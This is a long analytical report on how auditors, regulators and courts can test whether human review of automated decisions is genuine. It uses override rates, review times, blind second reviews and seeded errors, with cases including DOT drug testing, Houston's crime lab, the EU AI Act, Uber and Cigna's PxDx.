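de Figueiredo and colleagues reread 231 randomly chosen warrants and found several with very thin grounds for a search, but this was not a blind second review. They knew that a judge had approved every one, expected to find a few bad approvals, and had no fixed sample size. They also read 40 of the one-minute approvals, knowing how fast the judges had been, and found similar problems. Mixing fast and slow approvals and hiding the times would have shown whether the fast ones were worse.

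Warrants would still be hard to score, because two careful judges can disagree about probable cause. An auditor can measure how often this happens by giving some cases to two second reviewers. If the reviewers disagree with each other as often as with the original judge, their disagreements with the judge are little evidence of how careful the judge was.

### Rare errors and shared blind spots

Blind second reviews take more work when errors are rare. To estimate a 3% error rate to within half its value (1.5% to 4.5%), an auditor needs about 500 cases. A 1% rate requires about 1,500 cases and a 0.1% rate about 15,000, which is more than the benefits office approves in a year. Reviewing 15,000 cases at ten minutes each would take 2,500 hours.

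Even if a sample of 400 approvals contains no errors, the error rate could therefore still be as high as 0.75% by the rule of thumb for seeded tests (3/n). That would mean about 74 wrong decisions in 9,900.

A larger sample does not reveal errors that both reviewers overlook. Suppose the 400 approvals contained another ten errors, all caused by a rule that the whole office had misunderstood. The second reviewer would make the same mistake and agree with the first, so the auditor would report 3% when the true rate was 5.5%. The same thing happens if a document is missing from the file, or if the second reviewer is an AI model with the same weaknesses as the first system.

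Choosing a second reviewer from another office or profession reduces this risk, as does letting the reviewer gather new evidence, for example by phoning the claimant. The auditor can also add a few seeded errors to the second reviewer's pile. If the reviewer catches only 75% of them, the sample probably contains about 16 real errors rather than the 12 found. Seeded errors based on the same misunderstanding would not reveal that misunderstanding.

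Errors that everyone missed are sometimes found later. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly sample AI-generated research work and record each defect, its severity, and whether it was found during review, afterwards, or once the work was in use. They expect this to take the most effort of the oversight measures they recommend to companies.

### The five measures compared

| Measure | What it measures | What it costs | How people can game it | What it cannot show |
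|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Override rate** | How often reviewers change or reject outputs | Almost nothing | Override correct outputs or change trivial details | Whether the approvals and overrides were right |
| **Review time** | The longest a reviewer could have spent on a case | Little, if the software records opening times | Leave the case open | Whether the reviewer read or understood it |
| **Activity log** | Which evidence the reviewer opened, in what order, and the reasons they gave | Software changes, time spent writing reasons, and some loss of privacy | Open every file and paste in reasons | Whether the evidence affected the decision |
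| **Blind second review** | How many wrong outputs reviewers approved | Expert time, especially when errors are rare | Pick easy cases or reveal the first decision | Errors that both reviewers miss, or whether the first reviewer read the file |
| **Seeded errors** | The share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Time to build realistic cases and safeguards to stop them taking effect | Recognise test cases or warn colleagues | How often the system is wrong, or how reviewers handle errors unlike the planted ones |

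An auditor can save expert time by using review times to choose the sample. Suppose 1,000 of the office's 9,900 approvals fell below the floor. The auditor draws 200 of these and 200 of the rest, and shuffles them so the second reviewer can't tell them apart. If the review finds 16 errors among the fast approvals (8%) and four among the others (2%), the office made about 80 errors in the first group and 178 in the second, or 2.6% of all approvals. Dividing 20 errors by 400 cases would give 5%, which is too high because fast approvals are overrepresented in the sample. The fast approvals are four times as likely to be wrong, but more than two-thirds of the errors are in cases where the caseworker apparently had time to read the file.

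## What regulators ask for as proof of review

An auditor can choose among these measures, but most organisations will collect whatever evidence their regulator asks for. In a few industries, including aviation, regulators have required hidden test cases or relied on measured accuracy when deciding who may check whose work. The newer rules on automated decisions mostly describe what a good review involves and leave organisations to work out how to prove that theirs qualify.

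### Fake samples in American drug tests

American transport companies must test workers in safety-sensitive jobs, such as pilots and truck drivers, for drugs. From 1990 until the end of 2017, they also had to test the laboratories that analysed the samples. They did this by sending unannounced "blind specimens", urine samples with known contents, in ordinary packaging and under an invented donor's name.

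Companies at first had to send three blind specimens for every 100 real ones. In 2001 this fell to one per 100, with a maximum of 50 a quarter. Under the original rule, about 80% of a large employer's blind specimens had to be free of drugs, and the rest had to cover the tested drugs about equally. That mix tested whether laboratories reported drugs in clean samples, which is like a reviewer overturning a correct output, and whether they missed drugs in positive ones, which is like approving a wrong output.

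The Department of Transportation's *Procedures for Transportation Workplace Drug and Alcohol Testing Programs* (2017) ended the blind-specimen requirement. The department's main reason was that blind specimens had not revealed any false positives in more than 25 years. It added that a federal programme already inspects the laboratories twice a year and sends them test samples every quarter. A worker who disputes a result can also have a second portion of the sample tested elsewhere. In its earlier proposal, the department had blamed the discrepancies it knew of on the manufacturers of the blind specimens.

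Of the 25 comments on the change, ten opposed it. Some objected that the department had presented no figures on false negatives, the samples in which a laboratory missed drugs. The department called this concern speculative because none of the laboratories or manufacturers that commented had supplied data showing such errors.

The objection was a good one, because a worker wrongly accused of taking drugs has good reason to ask for a second test, but nobody asks for one after a negative result. Blind specimens containing drugs were therefore most useful for finding false negatives, which the department did not count. Employers knew what they had sent and what the laboratory had reported, so the department could have asked them for the figures before ending the blind tests.

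Under the original rule, an employer with 5,000 real tests a year would have sent the laboratory 150 blind specimens, about 30 of them containing drugs. Even if the laboratory had detected all 30, its true miss rate could have been as high as 10%. Pooling results from hundreds of employers would have given a much more precise estimate.

Opponents also pointed out that the same rule added four prescription opioids to the tests. Twenty-five years of results for other drugs were weaker evidence about the opioids. Others feared that laboratories would become less careful once the blind specimens stopped. The department thought this unlikely because laboratories need a reputation for accuracy to stay in business.

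### Letting pharmacy technicians check each other

Hospital pharmacies fill a drawer, or cassette, with each patient's individual doses. In California, technicians could fill the cassettes, but a pharmacist had to check them. Around 2000, two hospitals in Los Angeles County asked the state pharmacy board to waive this rule so they could test whether trained technicians checked cassettes as well as pharmacists did.

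*Evaluating the accuracy of technicians and pharmacists in checking unit dose medication* (Ambrose, Saya and colleagues, 2002) reports an accuracy of 99.89% for technicians and 99.52% for pharmacists. The trial had set a minimum of 99.8% for technicians in advance, which the pharmacists would not have met. Until then, a check had been accepted if a licensed pharmacist did it.

The board later voted to let technicians do the checking, and the rule took effect in January 2007. Cedars-Sinai, one of the two hospitals, said in a statement in Medical Xpress' *Tech-check-tech* (2007) that the trial had played a key role in the decision, as had a separate study of the medication errors that pharmacists prevented when they no longer had to check cassettes. The board was therefore comparing two ways pharmacists could spend their time, as well as how accurately pharmacists and technicians checked.

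The California State Board of Pharmacy's *Technicians in Hospitals with Clinical Pharmacy Programs* (2006) also kept pharmacists involved where judgment mattered more. It required a pharmacist to have already approved the patient's order and checked any product the pharmacy mixed or repackaged.

If the accuracy figures give the share of doses that were right after the check, they depend partly on how many were wrong beforehand. Suppose 50 of every 10,000 doses were wrong when they reached the checker. Someone who approved every cassette unopened would score 99.5%, about the same as the pharmacists. To reach 99.8%, a checker would have to catch 30 of the 50 errors. If only 20 of every 10,000 doses were wrong beforehand, someone who approved every cassette unopened would also score 99.8%.

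The trial also measured the pharmacists first, as a baseline, and the technicians later, after special training and under close supervision. The technicians may have received better-filled cassettes or been more aware of being watched.

Planted errors avoid the first problem because the tester knows how many there are to find. Pharmacy Times (2003) describes studies in which an independent double check caught 93% to 97% of the artificial errors put into simulated orders and medication carts. The journal reviewers and software testers described earlier caught a far smaller share, probably because comparing a pill with an order usually has one clear answer. One Canadian hospital planted three or four errors in the cassettes for each of six wards before it certified a technician as a checker. It still set the pass mark at 99.8% accuracy instead of requiring a catch rate, which would have been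 easier to understand.

### Crime laboratories and tests that are too easy

Accredited crime laboratories must give their analysts proficiency tests, but analysts at American laboratories know when they are taking one, according to the Houston Forensic Science Center (2016). The tests can also be easy. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) reports that firearms tests from Collaborative Testing Services, a major commercial provider, usually produce error rates of 1% or less. The company's president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make its tests easier.

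A test in 2023 gave a very different result. Examiners had to say whether a particular gun had fired any of four bullets, and it had fired none of them. One bullet was obviously from another type of firearm. For the other three, about 19% of answers were false matches and nearly half were "inconclusive". The examiners knew they were being tested, as always, so blinding can't explain the result. A harder set of bullets is a more likely explanation, though the professional association that investigated found that some examiners had guessed or relied on irrelevant information.

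Blinding may also matter. Hundl and colleagues report that, in a 1977 national study, laboratories made more errors of both kinds on samples disguised as ordinary work than on declared tests. A 2009 National Academy of Sciences report recommended blind tests, but a laboratory can still satisfy its accreditor without them.

Houston's laboratory voluntarily began testing its analysts with invented cases in 2015, and by 2018 it aimed to make them equal to 5% of each section's monthly casework. Analysts had completed 901 by the end of that year, and the laboratory judged every result satisfactory. They recognised 51 as tests, often because the handwriting on a form was too neat or the evidence too clean. The laboratory gives analysts a coffee-shop gift card for spotting a test and fines them $1 for a wrong guess, which helps it monitor whether they can tell the tests from real cases.

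Firearms examiners knew they were being checked in another 40 of the cases. That leaves 810 blind cases without a failure, which by the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below about 0.4%. But most were blood-alcohol or drug cases. Only 22 of the undetected ones were ordinary firearms tests, too few to rule out a 10% failure rate in the firearms section.

"Satisfactory" is also a lenient standard. By mid-2021 the laboratory had results from 51 firearms cases. *Blind testing in firearms* reports no false matches or false exclusions, but examiners called 74% of comparisons inconclusive when the items came from different guns and 31% when they came from the same gun. The laboratory accepted these answers because it had deliberately included damaged bullets and guns that leave poor marks. An examiner who answered "inconclusive" every time would also have made no errors, so a regulator that accepts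 test results as proof needs to know how the tester scored them.

The invented cases revealed problems that a test sent straight to an analyst would miss. In one, both the supervisor and the analyst overlooked a ticked box on the submission form requesting fingerprint work as well as drug analysis, so the laboratory added a third check. In another, an analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The analyst was right, because the staff who prepared the test had contaminated the sample.

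Houston also tried hiding the first examiner's conclusion from the second, who can normally see it. In eight of the 40 cases checked this way, the two reached different conclusions and had to discuss them. Scurich and Albright want laboratories to abandon checks in which the second examiner knows the first one's answer, because such checks tend to reinforce mistakes. One disagreement in five is a lot for a check often taken as confirmation, although the figures don't show how often the same examiners would have agreed if the second had seen the first one's conclusion.

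Costs varied widely. In 2018 the laboratory spent nearly $29,000 on test materials for toxicology and nothing for firearms, where it made its own. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme of this size needs at least two full-time staff. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* argues that the results will eventually provide an error rate for each type of forensic work as the laboratory practises it.

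### Four sets of rules on automated decisions

Rules on automated decisions require much less measurement. None of the four in the table sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

| | Number that reviewers must meet | Required test of reviewers | Who must show what |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UK data protection law** | None | None, though the regulator suggests one | The organisation, that a person had real influence on each decision |
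| **EU AI Act** | None, but two people must confirm some biometric matches | None | The provider, that people can oversee the system; the deployer, that it has assigned capable people |
| **Dutch guidance on EU data protection law** | None | None | The organisation, that human intervention is more than a formality |
| **California privacy rules** | None | None | The business, that a person understood and analysed the output and could change the decision |

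Requiring the same catch rate for everything from job applications to medical scans would be hard to justify. A regulator could still require organisations to measure their catch rate and explain why it is good enough, as it might with the software's accuracy.

### The UK's draft guidance

UK law gives people extra protection when a significant decision about them is "solely automated", which the law has defined since 2025 as having no meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) explains how the regulator interprets that phrase (ADM is automated decision-making). The ICO published this version on 31 March, and it was still a draft in June.

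According to the draft, a reviewer should assess the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, and should have the ability and authority to change it. The reviewer should also be trained to understand the system's logic and limitations, and consider the relevant data. These criteria apply to every decision about a person. Someone who designed the system or typed in the data does not count as a reviewer.

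The ICO gives an example of meaningful involvement in which an HR manager reviews an automated record of late arrivals before issuing a warning. The example assumes that the manager reviewed the record properly, but an inspector would need to check this.

The draft states that organisations should keep a record of how the person was involved. In ICO guidance, "should" means the regulator expects something, while "must" means the law requires it. The draft does not specify what the record should contain, so an organisation might keep only a name and the time of a click.

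The ICO does not accept occasional spot checks as meaningful involvement because the unchecked decisions remain solely automated. If a benefits office reviewed a random 5% of 10,000 claims, 9,500 claimants would get no human review, however good the checks were. If caseworkers review every claim, an auditor can still use a sample to test how well they do it, as in a blind second review.

People who receive a solely automated decision have a separate right to ask for a person to review it afterwards. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), also a draft, advises organisations to monitor the results of these reviews. If reviewers regularly change the decisions that people challenge, the system may have a fault. This is a sensible use of an override rate, because a high rate leads the organisation to investigate the software.

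### What the ICO found in recruitment

The employers described earlier believed that their hiring tools only supported human decisions, because a manager chose every successful candidate. They told the ICO that they required managers to look at candidates' scores, usually on a dashboard, and select by hand who would go through to the next stage.

The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Some managers rubber-stamped the rejection of these candidates, and others did not intervene at all. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals by Zinc, which sells background checks, in which 37% said they fully automated rejections.

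A manager with 500 applications and ten interview places has an obvious reason to start at the top of the software's ranking. So the software's most harmful errors, low scores for good candidates, are in the part nobody reads. An employer could test for this by giving a strong invented application a wrongly low score and seeing whether any manager notices.

The ICO allows an employer to let the tool decide if the employer tells candidates about the decision and lets them respond, ask for a person to step in, and contest the result. Otherwise, the employer must make sure that a person is meaningfully involved in each decision about each candidate.

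This choice makes a false claim of review especially harmful. An employer that wrongly believes its managers review every application will see no need for the safeguards. A rejected candidate then gets neither a real review at the time nor the right to request one later. People the ICO consulted said a key challenge was showing that human involvement is more than a token.

### "Mystery shopping" for reviewers

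In its AI audit toolkit, the ICO comes closer to asking for measurements. It expects organisations to log each override and the reasons for it, and to have a written test plan that sets out the sample size, the target accuracy and the acceptable level of error. Senior managers should see the results.

These numbers concern the AI system's accuracy, and each organisation chooses its own. The test results and the override log would still give an auditor most of the data needed to calculate the upper limit on the catch rate described earlier, though the toolkit does not include that calculation.

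The ICO's toolkit lists "mystery shopping" as an option. In retail, a mystery shopper poses as a customer to test the service. The ICO describes exercises in which "deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI", to make sure that the reviewer's input is meaningful.

Taken literally, the ICO's wording describes a test that begins only after a reviewer has disagreed with the system. Such a test might show whether the reviewer stands firm, but it could not assess a reviewer who approves everything. The ICO may have meant that testers should supply misleading information to see whether the reviewer disagrees, which would be a seeded error. Either way, this is the only one of the four regimes in which a regulator suggests deceiving reviewers to test them, and organisations do not have to follow the suggestion.

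### The EU's duty to make people aware

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system.

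Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to uses such as hiring and public benefits from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

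The Act is stricter about software than about reviewers. Providers must test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds that they define in advance, and must state each system's accuracy in its instructions. They don't have to state how often people using the system catch its errors. A hospital could therefore learn from the instructions that a system is right 95% of the time but not know how many of the errors its doctors will notice.

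The Act comes closest to setting a numerical requirement for reviewers in its rule on systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify it, although the law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities where this would be disproportionate. The Act does not require the first person's answer to be hidden from the second. If the second person can see it, their check may add less than intended, as the criticism of forensic laboratories suggests.

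In their paper on automation bias in the Act, Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that awareness is the right thing to require, and they ask whether the Act should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead. They argue that the focus on providers neglects causes that lie in a system's design and in the setting where people use it. For example, a provider can warn about over-reliance in the manual, but it does not decide how many cases a caseworker must finish each day.

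The difference affects what would count as compliance. If the duty is to make reviewers aware of automation bias, a provider could point to a training module and an on-screen warning. The doctors in the Pakistani trial would presumably have met that standard, although their training did not make them immune to it. If the duty were to reduce the bias, a provider would have to compare how people decide with and without wrong suggestions from the system.

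Laux and Ruschemeier propose a route between the two, in which the EU's harmonised standards would refer to the current state of research on automation bias. These standards are technical documents that spell out how to meet a law's general requirements, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply. A standard could, for instance, describe how to run a seeded-error test without fixing one pass mark for every system. It would still need to involve deployers, because a test in the provider's laboratory would not reproduce the workload in a busy benefits office.

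### Dutch questions and Californian conditions

The Dutch data protection authority addressed the same problem in 2025, in guidance on human intervention under the EU's general data protection law. The guidance covers the reviewers, their technology, the review process and the organisation's governance. Training alone is not enough, since a poorly designed screen or an impatient manager can prevent even a competent person from reviewing decisions properly. The guidance helps an organisation look for weaknesses, but it does not set a performance level that would establish whether a review was meaningful. EU law requires the organisation to demonstrate that it complies.

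California's privacy regulator has narrower rules on automated decision-making technology. They cover significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, loans and health care, but only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The rules took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

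A business can stay outside these rules if a person who knows how to interpret the output reviews and analyses it, along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft would also have covered technology that substantially facilitated human decisions. The regulator dropped that wording, which made it matter much more whether the human review was real.

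As in the UK, businesses have an incentive to claim that their human review is real. Those covered by the rules must notify people before using the technology, explain its decisions on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. A business whose managers analyse every output has none of these duties. Training records could help to show that a manager knew how to interpret a score, and a job description could show that the manager was allowed to reject it. Neither would show that the manager had analysed any particular applicant's score, and the rules do not specify what evidence would.

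## What courts have treated as proof of review

Where the rules don't say what would prove a real review, the court hearing the dispute has to decide. The cases below differ in what each side had to prove and in the stage at which the judges ruled.

| Case | Evidence about the review | What the court inferred | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Albathani v. INS, US, 2003** | One official decided more than 50 appeals in a day | Too little to show a lack of review | Final ruling on one man's case |
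| **Velesaca v. Decker, US, 2020** | Releases of low-risk detainees fell from about 47% to 3% | Officers had probably stopped judging cases individually | Preliminary injunction |
| **Uber drivers, Netherlands, 2023** | A description of the checks, without numbers | Uber had not shown that the checks were more than symbolic | Judgment on appeal |
| **SCHUFA, EU, 2023** | Low credit scores almost always led to refusal | Producing the score could itself count as the decision | Answer to a German court's question |
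| **Kisting-Leung v. Cigna, US, 2025** | An alleged average of 1.2 seconds a claim | If true, doctors could not have overseen the system | Before trial |

### Fifty appeals in a day

Albathani, a Lebanese asylum seeker, lost before an immigration judge and appealed to the Board of Immigration Appeals. A single board member upheld the decision without giving reasons, as the board's rules allowed. That member had decided more than 50 cases the same day, or about one every ten minutes over nine hours. Albathani argued that nobody could review appeals properly at that speed.

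The federal appeals court in Boston rejected the argument. It accepted that the workload was heavy but would not conclude from the numbers alone that the member had skipped the review. The case would have been different with evidence that the board systematically broke its own rules.

Ten minutes may be enough to review a simple appeal, especially if staff have already sorted the files, so it was not clearly too little time. The court could also examine the immigration judge's reasoning itself, which made the board member's review matter less than if it had been the last check.

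### Why officials get the benefit of the doubt

American courts presume that public officials have done their duty properly unless there is clear evidence that they haven't. The Supreme Court stated this rule, called the presumption of regularity, in *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926). A thin record therefore usually counts against a person who claims that an official didn't really review a decision. If the file contains only a signature, the court will normally assume that the official considered the case before signing.

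A second rule makes that assumption hard to test. In the 1930s the Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum fees that agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards, and the agents sued. In 1936 the Supreme Court held that whoever decides such a case must actually consider the evidence. The agents' lawyers later questioned the Secretary in court about how much of the record he had studied and what he had discussed with his staff. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941) the Supreme Court said this questioning should never have taken place. It reasoned that an official in the Secretary's position, like a judge, shouldn't have to explain under oath how carefully he read the papers.

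People have a right to an official's real consideration but usually can't ask the official whether they got it. The Supreme Court allowed exceptions in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) where there was a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, or where officials had left no findings that a court could review.

Figures about many decisions are another kind of evidence, and they can be collected without questioning individual officials. In *Velesaca v. Decker*, people arrested by the New York office of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) argued that it had stopped considering whether to release them. ICE officers use a computerised risk assessment to help decide whom to detain, and the law requires them to judge each person individually. From 2013 to June 2017, ICE released about 47% of the people it had assessed as low-risk. From then until September 2019,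 it released about 3%.

ICE denied having a no-release policy. In a preliminary ruling in March 2020, a federal judge in New York found that the challengers were likely to win and ordered the office to make individual decisions while the case continued.

The release rate was more informative than Albathani's case count because it compared similar people before and after a change. A 3% rate on its own might have meant that few detainees were suitable for release. But these were all people whom ICE considered low-risk, and it is hard to see how careful officers could have gone from releasing nearly half of them to releasing almost none. (The comparison would be weaker if the meaning of "low-risk" had changed, which is something an auditor should check whenever the software changes too.)

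The presumption of regularity and the Morgan rule protect public officials, so private insurers and employers can't normally rely on either. Claimants' lawyers can demand a company's logs and question its reviewers under oath. But if an American employer's health plan gives its administrator discretion to interpret the plan, judges overturn the administrator's interpretation only when it is unreasonable.

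### Uber's missing numbers

Dutch courts reached opposite conclusions about the same human checks. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers it suspected of fraud, and the drivers wanted to know how it had decided. EU data protection law gives people a right to information about the logic of a solely automated decision, so the case depended partly on whether humans had taken a real part in the decisions.

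In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's description of how it closed accounts and considered that the process involved meaningful human intervention. According to the law firm De Clercq, software flagged possible fraud, a specialised team investigated under internal protocols, and two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding. Uber said its risk team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand, but the court found that Uber had not shown this to be much more than "a purely symbolic act" (translation by the London barristers Fountain Court Chambers, 2023). WageIndicator's summary of the ruling, *April 2023*, adds that the court had no examples or figures showing what happened to drivers after a first warning and a temporary block.

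Those numbers would have worked much like an override rate. If the Kraków team had cleared one in five drivers the software flagged, Uber could at least have shown that its staff sometimes disagreed with the software.

The judgment concerned the drivers' right to information, so it did not settle whether any of them had committed fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati, three of the four drivers won on this point, while the court found too little evidence that Uber had wrongly refused the fourth. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), a Dutch commentary on this and two related judgments against Uber and its rival Ola, Metikoš (2023) says that the court largely granted the drivers' requests. Uber did not fully comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to Eurofound, the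 EU's agency for research on working conditions.

Uber is still disputing how much of its review is human. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined it nearly €825 million for deactivating drivers automatically. *Automated decisions*, a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that helped with the investigation, says the Dutch authority found no human intervention in temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, or in temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. Uber says it has never automated a permanent deactivation, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. The company told Reuters it would appeal (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*), so a court may have to examine its review records again.

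### When almost everyone follows the score

The first case on automated decisions to reach the EU's Court of Justice concerned the German credit bureau SCHUFA, according to Biber's *Judicial Interpretation of the Automated Decision-Making Practices in the EU*. SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender turned a woman down, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general explanation but kept the details secret, arguing that the lender had made the decision.

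The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse consumer loans when the score is too low. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. It left the German court to apply that ruling to the woman's case.

The banks' near-total agreement with the score mattered more here than it would in an audit of their staff, because the Court was asking how much the score influenced the outcome, not how carefully anyone had checked it. A company that cites a low override rate to show that its software is accurate may therefore also be providing evidence that the software makes the decisions.

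### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The figures came from internal spreadsheets that tracked the doctors' work. One doctor had refused 121,000 claims in that time.

The doctors used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". It compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. If the codes don't match, the claim goes to a company doctor, because many states require a doctor to review refusals on medical grounds. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening patients' files. One said it took 10 seconds to submit 50. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive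 whose team created the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx refusals.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. Giving each claim even 30 seconds would have taken 2,500 hours. The board member in Albathani spent about 500 times as long on each case, so the Cigna figure is much harder to explain as quick but real reading.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) said it used PxDx to speed up payments for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. Cigna says on its website that the process covers about 50 tests and procedures and matches codes without artificial intelligence. It also says that nobody goes without care, because the process applies only after treatment. According to Cigna, the software pays 94% of the claims automatically, medical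 directors review those where the codes don't match, and a doctor's office can appeal a refused claim or resubmit it with a corrected code.

The 94% is the software's approval rate, so it doesn't measure how often Cigna's doctors disagreed with the software. Neither Cigna's reply nor ProPublica's report gives the figure needed for that, which is how many of the other 6% the doctors decided to pay. The two accounts can both be true. If the 94% rate held in early 2022, the software would have handled at least 5 million claims in those two months and paid most of them immediately, while the doctors still refused 300,000 very quickly.

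Cigna's best argument is that a code check needs little medical judgment, because experts have already decided which diagnoses justify each test. One patient's case in the ProPublica report weakens this argument. Cigna refused to pay $350 for his vitamin D test, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, even though the test itself had found one. An outside reviewer who read his records decided the test was necessary, and Cigna paid.

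One case can't establish an error rate, and few others would come to light this way. In an internal document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. According to a later ProPublica report, the chair of a congressional committee noted that patients in Cigna's Medicare plans appealed about a fifth of refusals of advance approval, and that about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned. Those figures cover different plans and a different kind of request. The committee also asked Cigna how many PxDx refusals each doctor had made and how often appeals succeeded. That information would have been more useful.

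Cigna also timed its doctors in other work. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, report that Debby Day, a former medical director, found mistakes in files that nurses had prepared, such as the wrong body part or the wrong disease. In one file, a nurse listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day said that her bosses put her on an improvement plan and told her to work faster. If her account is right, Cigna discouraged careful review by using the same logs that an outsider would check for signs of carelessness.

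### Where the Cigna lawsuit stands

Several patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. No court in that case, Kisting-Leung v. Cigna, has yet decided whether the 1.2-second figure is accurate. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) ruled on a request to throw the case out. At that stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal violation.

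The patients said their health plans promised a decision by a medical director. Cigna replied that its medical directors did make the decisions, using PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd rejected Cigna's reading of the plan, even under the deferential standard for plan administrators. He held that the plan's wording could not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law also reserves refusals on medical grounds for licensed health professionals, and he wrote that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim allegedly could not even oversee the system.

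All six patients, however, lost their claims for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms entitling them to the money. Three also lost their claims about PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx refusal produced a particular letter and that the company had sent none to these three. They had no evidence to the contrary, so they could not rely on the speed of PxDx reviews.

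Cigna disputes the remaining claims. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and would not support the patients' case even if it were correct. It also says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal.

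Two patients remained in the case by August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the patients' lawyers had begun to question its witnesses. The Morgan rule would have made that questioning much harder if Cigna were a government department. The two sides proposed that the patients ask by 29 October for permission to represent everyone whose claims Cigna refused in this way, and that written arguments on the request continue until March 2027. The court has set the trial for 30 November 2027. Lawyers are sharing documents and witnesses with a similar case in Connecticut, Snyder v. The Cigna Group.

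### Would a court accept a seeded-error test?

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a seeded-error test can prove that human review of an AI system is real or not. American courts have dealt with planted cases in housing, where civil rights groups send Black and white "testers" to ask about the same flats and compare what each is told. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a Black tester whom an agent had lied to about vacancies could sue, even though she had never intended to rent.

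That tester was complaining about her own treatment, but a benefits claimant would have to connect the reviewers' test scores to a decision that contained no planted error. Whether the claimant can do so depends on what they need to prove.

Suppose the office's software is wrong 4% of the time and its caseworkers catch 40% of seeded errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate and never overturn a correct recommendation, about 2.4% of the recommendations they approve are wrong. The test is therefore poor evidence that any particular claimant deserved a different answer.

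The same test could be much better evidence that nobody reviewed the claim properly. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, the caseworkers catch 85% when told to look for errors. If they had looked that carefully at every file in the ordinary queue, they would have caught about 85% there too. The share of files that got such a review can therefore be at most:

40% ÷ 85% ≈ 47%

American civil courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not. The 47% figure narrowly favors the claimant, but it is too close to 50% to rely on. If the 40% came from 60 seeds, chance alone would leave a range of about 34% to 62%, before allowing for any uncertainty in the 85%. The calculation is also only a rough guide because attention comes in degrees.

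Judges may hesitate to decide one person's case on a percentage alone. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a driver said that a bus had forced her off the road at night, and only one company had a licence to run buses on that street. Massachusetts' highest court held that this was not enough to show that the bus belonged to the company. A claimant would be wise to combine a poor catch rate with evidence about their own file, such as a log showing that the caseworker never opened it.

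Courts accept statistics more readily in group lawsuits. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), workers at an Iowa pork plant wanted pay for time spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson had not recorded that time, so an expert analysed 744 videotaped observations and calculated averages of 18 minutes a day for some departments and about 21 for another. The Supreme Court allowed the workers to use the averages because each of them could have relied on the same sample in an individual lawsuit.

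Claimants could argue that an office's average catch rate likewise applies to all of them, especially if the office kept no better records. The argument works best when caseworkers have similar files, training and workloads. If one caseworker catches 90% of errors and another 10%, an average of 50% describes neither. Tyson's workers also benefited from an older rule for wage cases, which stops employers from profiting when they fail to keep the time records the law requires. A benefits office may have no equivalent duty to keep records. Cigna is already arguing that its refusals differ too much for a single group case.

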